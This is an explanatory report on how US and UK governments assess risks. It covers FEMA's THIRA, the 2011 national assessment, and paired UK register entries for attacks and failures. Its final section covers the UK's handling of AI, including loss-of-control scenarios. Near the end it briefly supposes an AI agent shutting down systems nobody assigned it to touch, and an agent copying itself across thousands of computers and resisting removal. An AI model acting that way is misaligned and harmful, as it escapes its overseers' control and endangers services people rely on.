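FEMA's training page, *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)*, sets out three steps. Officials identify the threats and hazards that concern them, give each one context, and then set targets for what the community should be able to do. FEMA wants the whole community to take part so that the assessment includes local knowledge of the population and of how one failure might lead to another.

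Suppose a county has a chlorine plant. In the first step, its officials put a chlorine leak on the list. In the second, they describe a particular leak: a tank fails on a school day, the wind carries the gas towards a town, 5,000 people have to leave and 300 need decontamination. In the third, they set a target, such as being able to decontaminate 300 people within four hours. (These figures are invented.)

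In a connected exercise, the Stakeholder Preparedness Review, the county then compares the target with what it can already do. If its teams could decontaminate only 120 people in four hours, the gap would be 180 people. The county could close it by training more staff or making an agreement with its neighbours.

Likelihood matters much less in a THIRA than in the UK register. RAND describes the purpose of a THIRA as finding the threats and hazards that most stress a jurisdiction's capabilities, which depends mainly on impact. Officials still need a rough idea of likelihood when they choose what to list, so that they can leave out very unlikely events such as an asteroid strike. But once the chlorine leak is on the list, the target is 300 people whether such a leak happens once in 20 years or once in 200.

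This is useful for deliberate acts because it doesn't require a county sheriff to estimate the chance that a terrorist will attack the plant in the next two years, which the sheriff has no good way to do.

The disadvantage appears when money is short. Suppose the county also has too few boats for a flood rescue, and can afford either boats or decontamination equipment. It can't tell from the two gaps which to fix first. If floods happened every ten years, that would be a strong argument for the boats, but the county would have to get that information elsewhere. One possible source is a second assessment, which FEMA requires for certain grants and communities carry out when they write a plan to reduce damage from hazards.

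In 2018, half of states and territories and 40% of participating tribal governments named releases of hazardous materials as a concern, according to FEMA's *Hazardous Materials Incidents* (2019), a draft guide for local officials. They named no other technological hazard as often.

### A chemical leak with no known cause

FEMA points out that a chemical has the same potential for harm whether an accident, a malicious actor, a fire or the weather released it. For example, chlorine leaking from a railway tank wagon beside a town could kill residents in any of these cases.

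First responders to a chemical leak therefore don't need to know its cause. Under the procedure FEMA describes, they analyse the scene, plan a response, carry it out and evaluate the result. They first need to identify the chemical. A federal guidebook helps them do this quickly, and safety data sheets describe the chemical's dangers and the protection they need.

However, the event's classification depends heavily on its cause. The table compares some possible causes with the event descriptions in the 2011 national assessment.

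| Cause of the leak | Best match in the 2011 assessment |
|---|---|
| A worn valve fails | Accidental chemical release |
| A worker opens the wrong valve | Accidental chemical release |
| A terrorist opens the valve to kill residents | Chemical terrorism |
| A hacker opens it remotely | Cyber attack on physical infrastructure |
| A foreign agent opens it | No clear match, because the chemical terrorism entry covers only non-state actors |
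| A thief breaks the valve while stealing metal | No clear match, because the theft was deliberate but the leak was not |

The same leak could therefore belong to three different entries or to none. Even a leak caused by a terrorist does not fit neatly, because DHS described an attacker who "acquires, weaponizes, and releases" a chemical, and someone who opens a valve on a passing train has arguably only released it.

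The thief's case doesn't fit neatly into the three-way scheme, which separates accidents from attacks by whether someone meant to do harm. The thief did mean to do harm, but the harm was theft, not the leak. Most people would probably call the leak an accident, since nobody wanted it to happen. Officials more concerned with preventing it would group it with crimes, because fences and guards would help and better maintenance wouldn't.

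The classification also affects estimates of likelihood. Suppose a state has had 20 serious leaks in 40 years, and investigators know that 19 were accidents but never explained the other. Classifying it as sabotage instead of an accident hardly changes the accident rate of about one every two years, but it means the state has had one attack in 40 years instead of none. Because attacks are so rare, one unexplained event can greatly change the estimated likelihood of an attack.

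### An index for natural hazards only

FEMA's National Risk Index helps communities understand their risk from natural disasters. It doesn't cover attacks or industrial accidents. The index combines disaster losses with measures of each community's vulnerability and resilience, so a poor county can have a higher risk score than a rich one that loses the same amount to floods.

Natural hazards suit this approach because many have long records. If a county floods about once every 20 years and each flood does $10 million of damage, its expected loss is $500,000 a year. The same calculation for terrorism would give zero for almost every county, since most have never had an attack, and a very high figure for the few that have. These figures would be little help in deciding where to put guards.

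In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the index. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) was fairly positive about how FEMA had built it, noting that FEMA had consulted a variety of sources and experts and followed an established process to check its calculations and scores.

GAO criticized FEMA for not consistently testing how much the index's results would change with different data or methods, which could lead it to overestimate or underestimate parts of the risk. FEMA also hadn't explained how emergency managers should combine the index with its other tools, and had no regular way to learn whether they found the index useful. The index covers only the hazards with the best data, so these weaknesses would presumably be worse in one that added sabotage and software failures.

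### The 2011 national assessment

The Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011 was much more ambitious. After President Obama ordered a national preparedness programme, DHS led the assessment of 23 events to help decide what capabilities the country needed. A central goal was to compare adversarial threats numerically with natural and accidental hazards, according to an unclassified adaptation of the technical report, also called *Strategic National Risk Assessment*.

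#### Frequencies for attacks

Where DHS had enough information, it expressed the likelihood of both terrorist attacks and natural hazards as a number of events per year. Swiss officials refuse to do this for terrorist attacks. DHS tried to allow for uncertainty by giving low, best and high estimates, and it named incomplete knowledge of attackers' abilities and intentions as one source of that uncertainty.

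Using a yearly frequency avoids the UK's problem of judging threats over two years and hazards over five. It also distinguishes better between common events. If an event happens at random about once every ten years, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. For one that happens twice a year, the chance is almost 100%. The UK would put both in its top likelihood band, but in the US assessment the second would have 20 times the frequency of the first.

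The events are less comparable than their frequencies suggest, because DHS set different minimum sizes for different types of event. A flood or an earthquake counted only if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses. An armed assault counted if it injured at least one person, and a cyber attack on data counted only if it cost at least $1 billion. A lower threshold includes more small events, which raises the frequency and lowers the average harm. If DHS had counted only assaults that killed at least ten people, assaults would have looked rarer and more harmful on average, though the actual danger would have been the same.

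#### No single score

DHS looked at six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, social displacement, psychological distress and environmental damage. It did not combine them into an overall risk score for each event, because it considered putting them all on one scale infeasible. The Swiss, by contrast, convert each kind of harm into francs.

The value placed on a life can change which hazard ranks as worse. Suppose floods kill two people a year on average and cost $40 million, while attacks kill six and cost $10 million. If officials value a life at $5 million, the floods are worse, at $50 million a year against $40 million. If they value a life at $10 million, the attacks are worse, at $70 million against $60 million. DHS left the choice of value to the people who used the results.

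DHS also aimed for only a rough comparison, within a factor of about ten, and reported only those differences that were still significant after allowing for the uncertainty. Suppose officials had these estimates for three events:

| Event | Deaths each time | How often | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 10 | Once in 2 to 5 years | 2 to 5 |
| Terrorist attack | 200 | Once in 10 to 1,000 years | 0.2 to 20 |
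| Influenza pandemic | 300,000 | Once in 30 to 100 years | 3,000 to 10,000 |

It is impossible to tell from this whether the flood or the attack is the greater risk to life, but the pandemic is clearly worse than either and would remain so under any plausible estimate for the attack. This seems a sensible way to compare threats with hazards, because a government can draw the conclusions its evidence supports without having to rank risks that the evidence can't separate.

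#### What the assessment missed

DHS acknowledged several limitations, including that its method did not model how terrorists change their tactics when defences change, the difficulty Brown and Cox raised.

The assessment may also have understated rare but very severe events where the estimates came from historical records. DHS thought this was particularly true of technological accidents. Dam failure is a plausible example, because the entry covers any failure that kills at least one person, and the record could contain several small failures but no catastrophic one. The average of past deaths would then be a poor guide to how many people could die if a large dam above a city failed.

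DHS described events in words instead of numbers when the information was too poor, as with the frequency of very damaging space weather. It left out long-running problems such as drug trafficking, much as the UK now leaves chronic risks out of its register. It also left out electric grid failure, although participants suggested adding it to a later edition. This omission is surprising because grid failures can have natural, accidental or deliberate causes, and DHS noted that a cyber attack could cause one.

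Most of the results are classified, including the attack frequencies. The unclassified version explains how analysts produced the figures for attacks but omits the figures. People outside government can therefore see how floods compare with dam failures but not how either compares with terrorism, which was the new part of the assessment.

#### What happened afterwards

In 2016 DHS asked RAND to assess natural and man-made risks together again, to identify the greatest ones and help the department set priorities. RAND (2018) published the method and results. PEER, a campaign group, said that officials had completed an unclassified update of the original assessment in 2015 but not released it. Even after suing under the Freedom of Information Act, PEER could not find out which agency had the current version.

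### Should terrorism and natural disasters share a score?

Before the 2011 assessment, Congress had already asked for an independent review of DHS's methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) fulfilled that request and cited Cox's criticism of the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". The review committee considered the department's general understanding of the problem separately from the many ways it applied that understanding.

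Few people would deny that the risk of an attack depends in some way on threat, vulnerability and consequence. But a committee could accept that and still reject a particular model built on it, such as scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores.

The same applies to comparing attacks with natural disasters. It makes sense for a government to consider both when it sets priorities, because the money comes from the same budget. Problems arise when someone turns each into a number and adds or ranks the numbers.

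One reason for caution in combining hazard and threat scores is that the evidence behind them can differ in quality. A flood score may rest on a century of measurements and an attack score on a few experts' opinions, but readers can't tell from the total which part is well supported. For example, a city with a flood score of 30 and a terrorism score of 20 has a total of 50. If the terrorism score could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the total could be anywhere from 32 to 230, however good the flood data is.

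Another reason is that attackers, unlike floods, can switch targets. If a city builds a flood wall, the drop in its flood score mostly reflects a real reduction in risk, but if it protects its stadium, some of the drop in its terrorism score may reflect risk that has moved to somebody else. A minister who compared the two drops would tend to overspend on guarding particular targets.

These objections to a single total have less force against DHS's 2011 assessment, which kept different harms separate and published no ranking finer than the evidence allowed. They don't apply to the THIRA, because a county can set targets for decontamination or evacuation without having to put an attack and a flood on the same scale.

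### The planned register of "natural and malign risks"

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (White House, 2025), that would give states and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. It also required the national security adviser to coordinate development of a National Risk Register within 240 days. The register was to identify and quantify "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure, related systems, and their users".

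*Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*, a law firm's summary of the order, says the results are meant to inform the intelligence agencies, private and state investment, and federal budget priorities. It gives the deadline as 14 November 2025.

The deadline passed without a public register, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than a year later. Officials may have a classified one. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for Congress, noted in March that the policy documents required by the order were still not available. The president issued one of them, the White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), on 23 June, but it refers to the register as something the government has yet to implement.

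#### Where accidents fit

Taken literally, "natural and malign" leaves out accidents, such as a dam collapsing because of poor maintenance or a faulty software update stopping trains and hospitals. It would exclude all four technological events in the 2011 assessment. The Congressional Research Service lists accidents and ageing among the risks to infrastructure, separately from natural hazards and attacks, so this would be a large gap in a register about infrastructure.

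The drafters more likely used "natural" loosely, to mean anything without hostile intent. The resilience strategy partly supports this reading. Its goal is that "no adversary or hazard" should be able to hold the country at risk, and US officials have long counted accidents as hazards. DHS's official glossary of risk terms, for example, has an entry for "accidental hazard" (DHS, 2010). The strategy also calls on industry to remove single points of failure and on governments to modernise old infrastructure, which would prevent accidents as well as limit the damage from attacks.

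Still, the strategy doesn't define "hazard", and its one clear example of a hazard to infrastructure is space weather, which is natural. Some readers expect the register to concentrate on attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* contrasts the register with the all-hazards approach and predicts a focus on specific, high-priority risks such as Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. That focus would fill a gap in the 2011 assessment, which mostly considered attackers who weren't working for a state, but it could easily leave accidents with less attention than before.

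The wording could matter if federal budgets follow the register's scores, because work on an unscored risk would then be harder to fund. An agency that wanted to repair a dam might have to present it as a terrorist target or a flood risk, whichever scored higher, even though the real problem was old concrete.

#### Moving away from all-hazards planning

The White House argues in the strategy that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". It says the federal government treats every kind of incident in much the same way and pays for too many routine ones, while the cost of disasters keeps rising. It wants to direct money to the investments with the highest returns.

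Comparing returns is a reasonable aim, and the THIRA does not help much with it because it shows what a community lacks but not which shortage is most likely to matter. But calculating returns requires probabilities. Spending $5 million to save $100 million in a disaster is worthwhile if the disaster has a 10% chance of happening during the life of the investment, but not if it has a 1% chance. For attacks, officials would have to rely on the same estimates that make terrorism scores so unreliable.

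The White House also wants officials to assess risks realistically and not to rely on "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This would prevent officials from spending large sums on far-fetched plots. It could also exclude serious risks that haven't happened yet, such as a coronavirus pandemic before 2020. DHS had already warned that its own method might not adequately capture rare, severe accidents, so this approach could lead officials to neglect accidents too.

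#### Earlier attempts to list infrastructure

Quantifying risks to national infrastructure also requires deciding what to count. The Congressional Research Service describes an earlier federal attempt that went badly. DHS's list of important national assets grew from 160 in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, after the department asked the states for suggestions, and came to include petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations separately.

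DHS later tightened the rules and judged assets by the deaths, economic losses, evacuations and damage to national security that their loss would cause. By May 2021 a shorter priority list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top category. But some states had stopped contributing. Several said they lacked the expertise to write scenarios or model complicated infrastructure. Those who told auditors the list was of little use included officials at the federal agency responsible for it.

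This is a reason for caution about a plan that gives states more of the work. A state that couldn't model the failure of its power grid for the old list probably couldn't quantify the risk for a new one without help. It would also depend on federal intelligence to estimate how likely an attack was.

The register may replace some existing tools or be used alongside them. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, wrote in *President Trump Issues Executive Order Calling on State and Local Governments* (2025) that it was unclear whether the government would merge the National Risk Index into the register. FEMA was still running the index when GAO reported in September 2026. The White House also plans to revise risk assessment requirements for infrastructure but hasn't explained how.

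If officials extend the register beyond natural disasters and attacks, they could reuse the "technological/accidental" group from the 2011 assessment instead of creating a new category. They could also add the grid and transport failures that participants in that assessment had wanted to include.

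## Paired entries for attacks and failures with the same effects

A government that sorts risks by intent lists some disruptions more than once. Paired entries are separate register entries for an attack and a non-malicious failure that would have much the same effects. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) has many. It lists a loss of gas supplies three times, as a conventional attack, a cyber attack and an infrastructure failure. Railways, aviation, nuclear sites and retail banks each have at least one entry for an attack and one for an accident or fault. The 2011 US national assessment likewise listed accidental and deliberate food contamination separately.

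Separate entries for attacks and failures with the same effects may look odd in a system meant to prepare for common consequences, because different causes often need the same plans. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, an entry from the 2023 register, notes that burst pipes and extreme weather would need broadly the same response.

Officials seem to pair the entries mainly because they estimate the likelihood of attacks and failures differently. They could combine the two estimates into one percentage, but they would first have to make each one separately.

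### Data, water and space in the 2026 register

The 2026 UK register has two entries for data infrastructure, two for water and three for the loss of space services. All seven have a likelihood of 5–25%, so the table compares only their scenarios, periods and impact scores. Infosecurity Magazine reported the scores for the two cyber attacks, and the rest come from the UK government's 2026 chart. The scenarios for space and for water failure follow the 2023 wording.

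| Entry | Scenario | Period | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Attackers disrupt one or more shared data centres and steal data | 2 years | Moderate |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | National disruption without an attacker | 5 years | Significant |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Malware stops a water company from monitoring or controlling its systems | 2 years | Moderate |
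| Water infrastructure failure | One or more treatment works fail in one region | 5 years | Catastrophic |
| Deliberate disruption of space systems | A hostile state or its proxy attacks satellites or related services | 2 years | Significant |
| Accidental disruption of space services | Debris hits a satellite and starts a chain of collisions | 5 years | Significant |
| Severe space weather | A solar storm like the one in 1859 lasts one to two weeks | 5 years | Significant |

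#### Data infrastructure

The two data entries differ more than their titles suggest. In the attack entry, attackers disrupt services at colocation data centres, where many companies rent space for their own servers, and steal customer data and intellectual property. Restoring services could take days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. A fire could shut down the same building without exposing anyone's data to criminals.

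The entries also differ in scale. The attack could involve a single data centre, while the disruption is national. The higher impact score for the disruption therefore doesn't show that a fault would be worse than an attack of the same size.

#### Water

The gap between the water scores is wider and harder to explain. In 2026, the government raised the impact score for a water infrastructure failure from minor, the lowest score, to catastrophic. Yet it scored the cyber attack as only moderate, even though the attack could disrupt water and sewage services for a large population and recovery could take several months.

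The attack may score lower because officials assumed fewer people would lose their water, or because its score is an average. The score matches the chart's single point for cyber attacks on infrastructure, which in 2023 combined nine attacks on targets ranging from gas supplies to hospitals, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attacks on infrastructure*. Either way, a planner who compared the two scores might wrongly conclude that losing water to a hacker matters much less than losing it to a broken treatment works.

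The response to both would be similar. Water companies in England have to supply affected customers by other means within 24 hours. They can bring in tankers, borrow equipment from other companies and reroute water through their own pipes. They give priority to vulnerable people and to places such as care homes and prisons. Tankers would work equally well in either case, but rerouting might be harder after a cyber attack because the malware could have disabled the systems that control the pumps and valves.

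#### Space services

Of the three space risks, accidental disruption has moved furthest on the chart. In 2025 the Cabinet Office gave it a likelihood of 0.2–1% and a moderate impact, so its estimated likelihood must have risen at least fivefold since then. The UK government's 2026 guide mentions greater reliance on satellites. That would explain a higher impact score, but not a higher likelihood, unless officials also changed the scenario.

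The Cabinet Office's *Disruption of space-based services*, the 2023 entry on accidents, describes space weather and attacks as variations of the same risk. They would have similar effects on services on the ground, although the scale and duration would differ. According to the Cabinet Office's *Deliberate disruption of UK space systems and space-based services*, recovery from an attack could take minutes if the interference was temporary, but replacing a permanently damaged satellite could take years. Satellite navigation would take several days to recover from a solar storm.

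A solar storm could also cut power in some regions. The Cabinet Office's *Severe space weather* warns that damaged transformers in remote coastal areas could take several months to replace, so those areas would need mobile generators as well as a substitute for satellite navigation. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) gives the warning time as minutes to hours for solar radiation storms and none for radio blackouts. A hostile state would presumably give no warning, and in the register's scenario it also tries to avoid blame.

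#### Who is responsible

The Met Office assesses the risk of space weather, according to Professional Security's *resilience to severe space weather*. The science department took over coordination of the government's work on space weather in December 2025, according to Insurance Business' *UK not fully prepared for severe space weather, audit finds*. The environment department would coordinate any national response to a loss of drinking water. It would normally own the risk of a cyber attack on water too, because it handles water policy day to day, but it would need the intelligence agencies' help to estimate the likelihood of an attack.

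Regulation can also cover both the attack and the failure in a pair. UK data centres have had no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience, and the government plans to have Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversee them. A rule requiring a tested backup in another city would help after a fire or an attack, while a rule about passwords would help only against attackers.

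### The "digital resilience failure" entry

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. In the foreword to the register published the following January, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that the outage had revealed how widely a technology failure could affect essential services. But the register had no general entry for such a failure. Its closest entries covered faults at a bank or in the financial markets, and the loss of all phone and internet connections at once. None of them resembled the CrowdStrike outage, in which hospitals and airlines lost their computers but the phones still worked.

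The government added "digital resilience failure" to the public register in July 2026, two years after the outage. Officials may have added it to the classified assessment earlier. The register's more severe scenario also includes failures of smartphones, smart devices and broadcasting, which a faulty update for Windows computers would not cause by itself.

On the 2026 chart, the entry has a significant impact and a 5–25% likelihood, but both scores are very uncertain. The economic cost alone could range from hundreds of millions of pounds to tens of billions. The expected loss could therefore be £1 million (a 1% chance of losing £100 million) or £2.5 billion (a 25% chance of losing £10 billion). The wide range fairly reflects how little anyone knows about such a failure, but it is almost no help to a hospital manager deciding how much to spend on backup systems.

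Splitting the entry might help more than analyzing a single scenario further. Officials could write separate scenarios, as they do for floods, with a widely used program failing for a day in one and communications and payments failing for weeks in the other. The shorter outage has a recent precedent, so its range should be much narrower.

The new entry also has no obvious counterpart among the cyber attack entries. A hostile state could cause a similar outage by tampering with an update from a trusted supplier. Most of the register's cyber attack entries cover a single sector, such as gas, transport or health, so an attack that spread through a supplier to all of these sectors would not fit neatly into any one entry.

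### Responding before anyone knows the cause

In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness said that a digital failure has immediate and profound effects whether it is malicious or not. Responders therefore have to start work before they know whether the failure is malicious, as they did in the CrowdStrike outage and in two major power failures in 2025.

In the CrowdStrike case, the cause was uncertain for only a few hours. The company withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, and its chief executive said publicly that morning that the outage was not a cyber attack. British officials coordinated their response through COBR, the government's system for handling crises. Many doctors' surgeries went back to paper while technicians repaired computers, often one at a time. CrowdStrike published its full technical explanation in August, after the repairs were largely finished.

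On the night of 20 March 2025, a fire at an electricity substation in west London cut power to tens of thousands of homes and businesses and closed Heathrow airport for most of the next day. Firefighters fought the fire and engineers rerouted electricity without knowing the cause. The Metropolitan Police put counter-terrorism officers in charge of its inquiry because of the effect on critical infrastructure, although it had no sign of foul play. By the following evening the police were no longer treating the fire as suspicious. In July the National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's electricity system, reported that moisture entering part of a transformer had probably caused the fire. A 2018 test had found signs of the problem.

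Ruling out an attack took longer after the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Many people suspected hackers, and the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, declined to rule out any cause. Grid operators restarted power stations, imported electricity from France and Morocco, and had restored nearly all supplies by the next morning. Spain's grid operator said that day that it had found no sign of an intrusion, but a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. In June the Spanish government concluded that the grid had failed to control a voltage surge, and said that investigators had found no evidence of a cyber attack.

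In each case the organisations that ran the affected system led the repairs, and investigators worked alongside them. The UK's arrangements are meant to allow this. The environment department, for instance, can take charge of a water shortage without first finding out whether someone caused it. The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* also allows the lead to change later. In floods, for example, the environment department leads the response and the department for local government leads the recovery. According to the Cabinet Office, the directorate that has run COBR since 2025 covers both malicious and non-malicious risks. The Cabinet Office's guide to crisis response in central government, *The Amber Book* (2025), keeps the long-standing principle of subsidiarity, or leaving decisions to the lowest suitable level, so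 a local fire commander doesn't have to wait for ministers to decide whether a fire was sabotage.

Still, the cause can matter early in a digital emergency. After a faulty update, the quickest solution is usually to remove it and restart the computers. After an attack, restarting too soon could give the attackers another chance to do damage and might destroy evidence. A hospital that reconnects its backups during an attack might lose those too, but searching for hackers after a simple fault could waste two days. At this point, its managers need to know whether it is safe to reconnect, but they don't need a full explanation.

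All three incidents turned out to be non-malicious, so they are weak evidence of how well the same approach would work against an attacker. The Spanish grid operators, for example, didn't have to deal with anyone trying to shut down the power stations again.

### The chance of an outage from either cause

Listing an attack and a fault separately can make an outage look less likely than it is. In an invented example, a city's water supply has a 12% chance of failing from an attack in the next two years and a 15% chance of failing from a fault in the next five. The UK chart would show each at 5–25%.

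The two probabilities must cover the same period before they can be combined. If the chance of an attack stays constant, 12% over two years is about 27% over five. The chance of no attack is then 73%, and the chance of no fault is 85%. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 73% × 85%, or 62%, so the chance of at least one outage is about 38%, well inside the top band.

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for attacks, but the result doesn't depend on it. The chance of an attack over five years can't be lower than the chance over the first two. Even if the danger of an attack disappeared after two years, the combined chance would be 1 − (88% × 85%), or 25.2%, still just inside the top band.

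Attacks and faults are also unlikely to be independent, since a water company that neglects its computers probably has more faults and is easier to attack. With the same 27% and 15%, the combined chance could be as low as 27%, if a fault occurred only in five-year periods that also had an attack, or as high as 42%, if the two never happened in the same five years. Both figures are in the top band, so the combined chance would be too.

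The official scores for the three space entries show how large the effect could be. Assuming the attack risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one of the three events in five years would be about 21% if each likelihood were at the bottom of its band, and about 73% if each were at the top. Most of that range falls in the top likelihood band, although none of the three entries is in that band.

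These calculations also assume that the events are independent, which is not quite right for space. The Cabinet Office warns that a solar storm would disrupt the tracking of satellites and debris for weeks, making collisions more likely. If some accidents would therefore follow storms, then for the same individual likelihoods, the chance of at least one event is a little lower than calculated and the chance of two at once is higher.

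Anyone deciding whether to buy a backup needs the combined chance of an attack or a fault. Suppose a group of hospitals could spend £2 million on a system that keeps patient records available offline, and that this would save £6 million in an outage. With a 27% chance of an attack over five years, the expected saving from attacks alone is about £1.6 million. With a 15% chance of a fault, the expected saving from faults alone is £0.9 million. Managers who looked at only one entry would reject the system. But the combined chance is 38%, so the expected saving is about £2.3 million even if they count only one outage, and the system is worth buying.

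### Separate entries or one for each consequence?

A register could instead have a single entry for each kind of disruption, such as "loss of drinking water", whatever the cause. Responders would have one scenario to rehearse, and the likelihood score would reflect the total risk. The entry would also cover outages that are hard to classify as attacks or failures, for example if an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision) shut down a system that nobody had told it to touch.

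But a single entry doesn't always give a combined estimate. For Switzerland's single entry on power outages, experts scored only an outage caused by thunderstorms, so the entry doesn't give the likelihood of a blackout from all causes combined.

A single entry could also lead officials to neglect one of the causes. *When digital systems fail*, a report by experts convened by the UN's disaster risk reduction office (UNDRR) in 2026, calls on governments to recognise non-intentional digital disruption as a core risk. It lists natural hazards, infrastructure failures and systems' dependence on each other as possible causes, and warns of a "digital pandemic", a large failure that spreads from one critical system to others. If a government gave its only entry for digital outages to its cyber security agency, officials there might well concentrate on hackers. With a separate entry for faults, someone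 is responsible for more mundane problems such as untested updates and overheating data centres.

But much of what the UN experts recommend would also help with attacks. They want governments to work out which sectors depend on each other, model chain reactions, and cooperate on keeping non-digital alternatives available. A pharmacy that can work from paper prescriptions, for example, can keep dispensing medicines whether an attack or an accident has shut down its computers. The report therefore supports a separate entry for accidental failures, but not separate response plans.

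It would probably be better to keep the paired entries and add a combined score than to use only one of these approaches. The UK government could group the two water entries under one number, with a letter for each, as it does with floods. It could also publish the chance of losing the water supply from any cause. The department that replaces pipes and the people who secure control systems would still have their own estimates.

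To combine the scores for an attack and a failure, officials would first have to define the same outage for both, such as half a million people without drinking water for a week. At present, a combined score would mix a catastrophic failure with a moderate attack. Officials would also have to assess both over the same period, at least when calculating the total.

Publishing the total chance of an outage would reveal very little about the secret chance of an attack, because the register uses wide bands, such as 5–25% for a fault and above 25% for the total. Exact figures would let anyone work out the secret one. If a fault had a 15% chance and an outage from either cause had a 38% chance, the chance of an attack would be about 27%, assuming attacks and faults are independent.

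## Where the UK has placed artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence has no entry of its own in the UK's National Risk Register. Since 2023 the government has classed AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, so officials describe it in a separate document and don't score its likelihood. The government also has scenarios for loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control and regaining control is hard or impossible. It keeps these in another list, which it doesn't seem to have published. In autumn 2026 ministers began preparing for emergencies involving AI agents.

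### AI in the 2023 and 2025 registers

In its explanation of the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". The government therefore accepted from the start that AI could contribute to sudden emergencies, but both of its examples were gradual: more harmful misinformation, and a less competitive economy if the country handled AI badly. It also listed AI among its examples of chronic risks, with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime.

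The Cabinet Office wrote that chronic risks "generally, but not always" develop over a longer period, so a fast-moving problem can still count as chronic if new rules would help more than an emergency response. The government's 2023 plans for AI were all policy measures. It would host a global summit on AI safety and set up a central team to monitor AI risks.

The January 2025 edition still classed AI as a chronic risk. That July, the government assessed AI more fully in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

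### How the Chronic Risks Analysis treats AI

The UK government argues that traditional probability-based assessments work less well for systemic, long-lasting problems. This makes sense for many of AI's effects. For example, some AI systems already make biased decisions, so the chance of at least one such decision in the next five years is 100%, and that figure is not useful for assessing the risk.

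Officials used a different procedure, reviewing the research on each risk and asking academics and other departments to challenge their account. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to consider how the risk might develop, and mapped the other risks it was most likely to affect. The resulting description of each risk gives examples of vulnerabilities, countermeasures and possible futures but no score from 1 to 5, so readers can't tell whether officials consider AI a greater danger than, say, foodborne disease.

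The AI chapter concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers these harms:

- biased or harmful outputs, caused by biases in the training data
- data poisoning, in which someone inserts harmful data to distort a model's outputs
- breaches of privacy and copyright
- misuse for disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material
- job losses, lower tax revenue and greater inequality
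- higher energy consumption

The chapter does not list loss of control. Its closest remark is that AI's rapid progress could outpace safety measures, but it doesn't describe what might happen then. The long-term uncertainties it lists are about jobs and an AI arms race between countries.

The chapter also links AI to two kinds of acute risk, both malicious: cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The government could have included accidents too, since it links another chronic risk, reliance on digital platforms, to a technological failure in the financial markets. The AI chapter covers the possibility that a terrorist might use AI to design a bioweapon, but not that an AI agent might accidentally shut down a payment system.

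The government describes many of the chapter's points as examples, so omitting loss of control doesn't prove that officials had dismissed it. The omission is still surprising because the first countermeasure in the chapter is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies loss of control, among other subjects.

### AI in the 2026 register

In its guide to the July 2026 edition, the UK government still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. It says it monitors how AI affects the risks in the register, but the only effect it mentions is that AI helps cyber attackers. It introduces the entries for digital resilience failure and data infrastructure under the heading "technology and AI", but attributes these risks to the country's reliance on vulnerable technology in general and does not mention anything an AI system might do by itself.

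AI can also affect the scores of other entries, because risk owners must take account of chronic risks, including AI. The officials responsible for the risk of a cyber attack on water infrastructure, for instance, have to consider whether AI helps the attackers. Those responsible for the risk of an accidental water failure should presumably consider whether an AI agent could cause one by mishandling the pumps. Loss of control could therefore influence the register without having its own entry, although the public can't see whether any official has considered it.

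Spreading a risk across many entries can hide its overall size. Suppose ten accidents each have a 3% chance of happening in the next five years, and AI agents add one percentage point to each. Every accident now has a 4% chance, which is in the same 1–5% band as before, so nothing on the chart changes. But if the ten additional risks are independent, the chance that AI agents will cause at least one of the accidents is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. An entry for "serious accident caused by an AI agent" would score 4 for likelihood, higher than any of the ten. (These figures are invented.)

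The rule about chronic risks also works only for emergencies that already have an entry in the register and a department responsible for them. If an AI agent copied itself to thousands of computers around the world and resisted attempts to remove it, but had not yet disrupted any service, it would be unclear whether any department had to plan for it.

### The answer of February 2026

In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government keeps all risks in the register under review, and that it already covered AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had an AI risk register that included loss-of-control scenarios.

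Jarvis neither promised to add the scenarios to the national register nor ruled it out, and he gave no reason for keeping them separate. None of the new entries described in the government's guide that July was about loss of control.

The same day, the science department received a question about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. The AI minister's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research by the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems do what people want. This research might help prevent a loss of control, but Narayan didn't name any arrangement for responding to one, such as who would take charge or how hospitals and power companies would get instructions.

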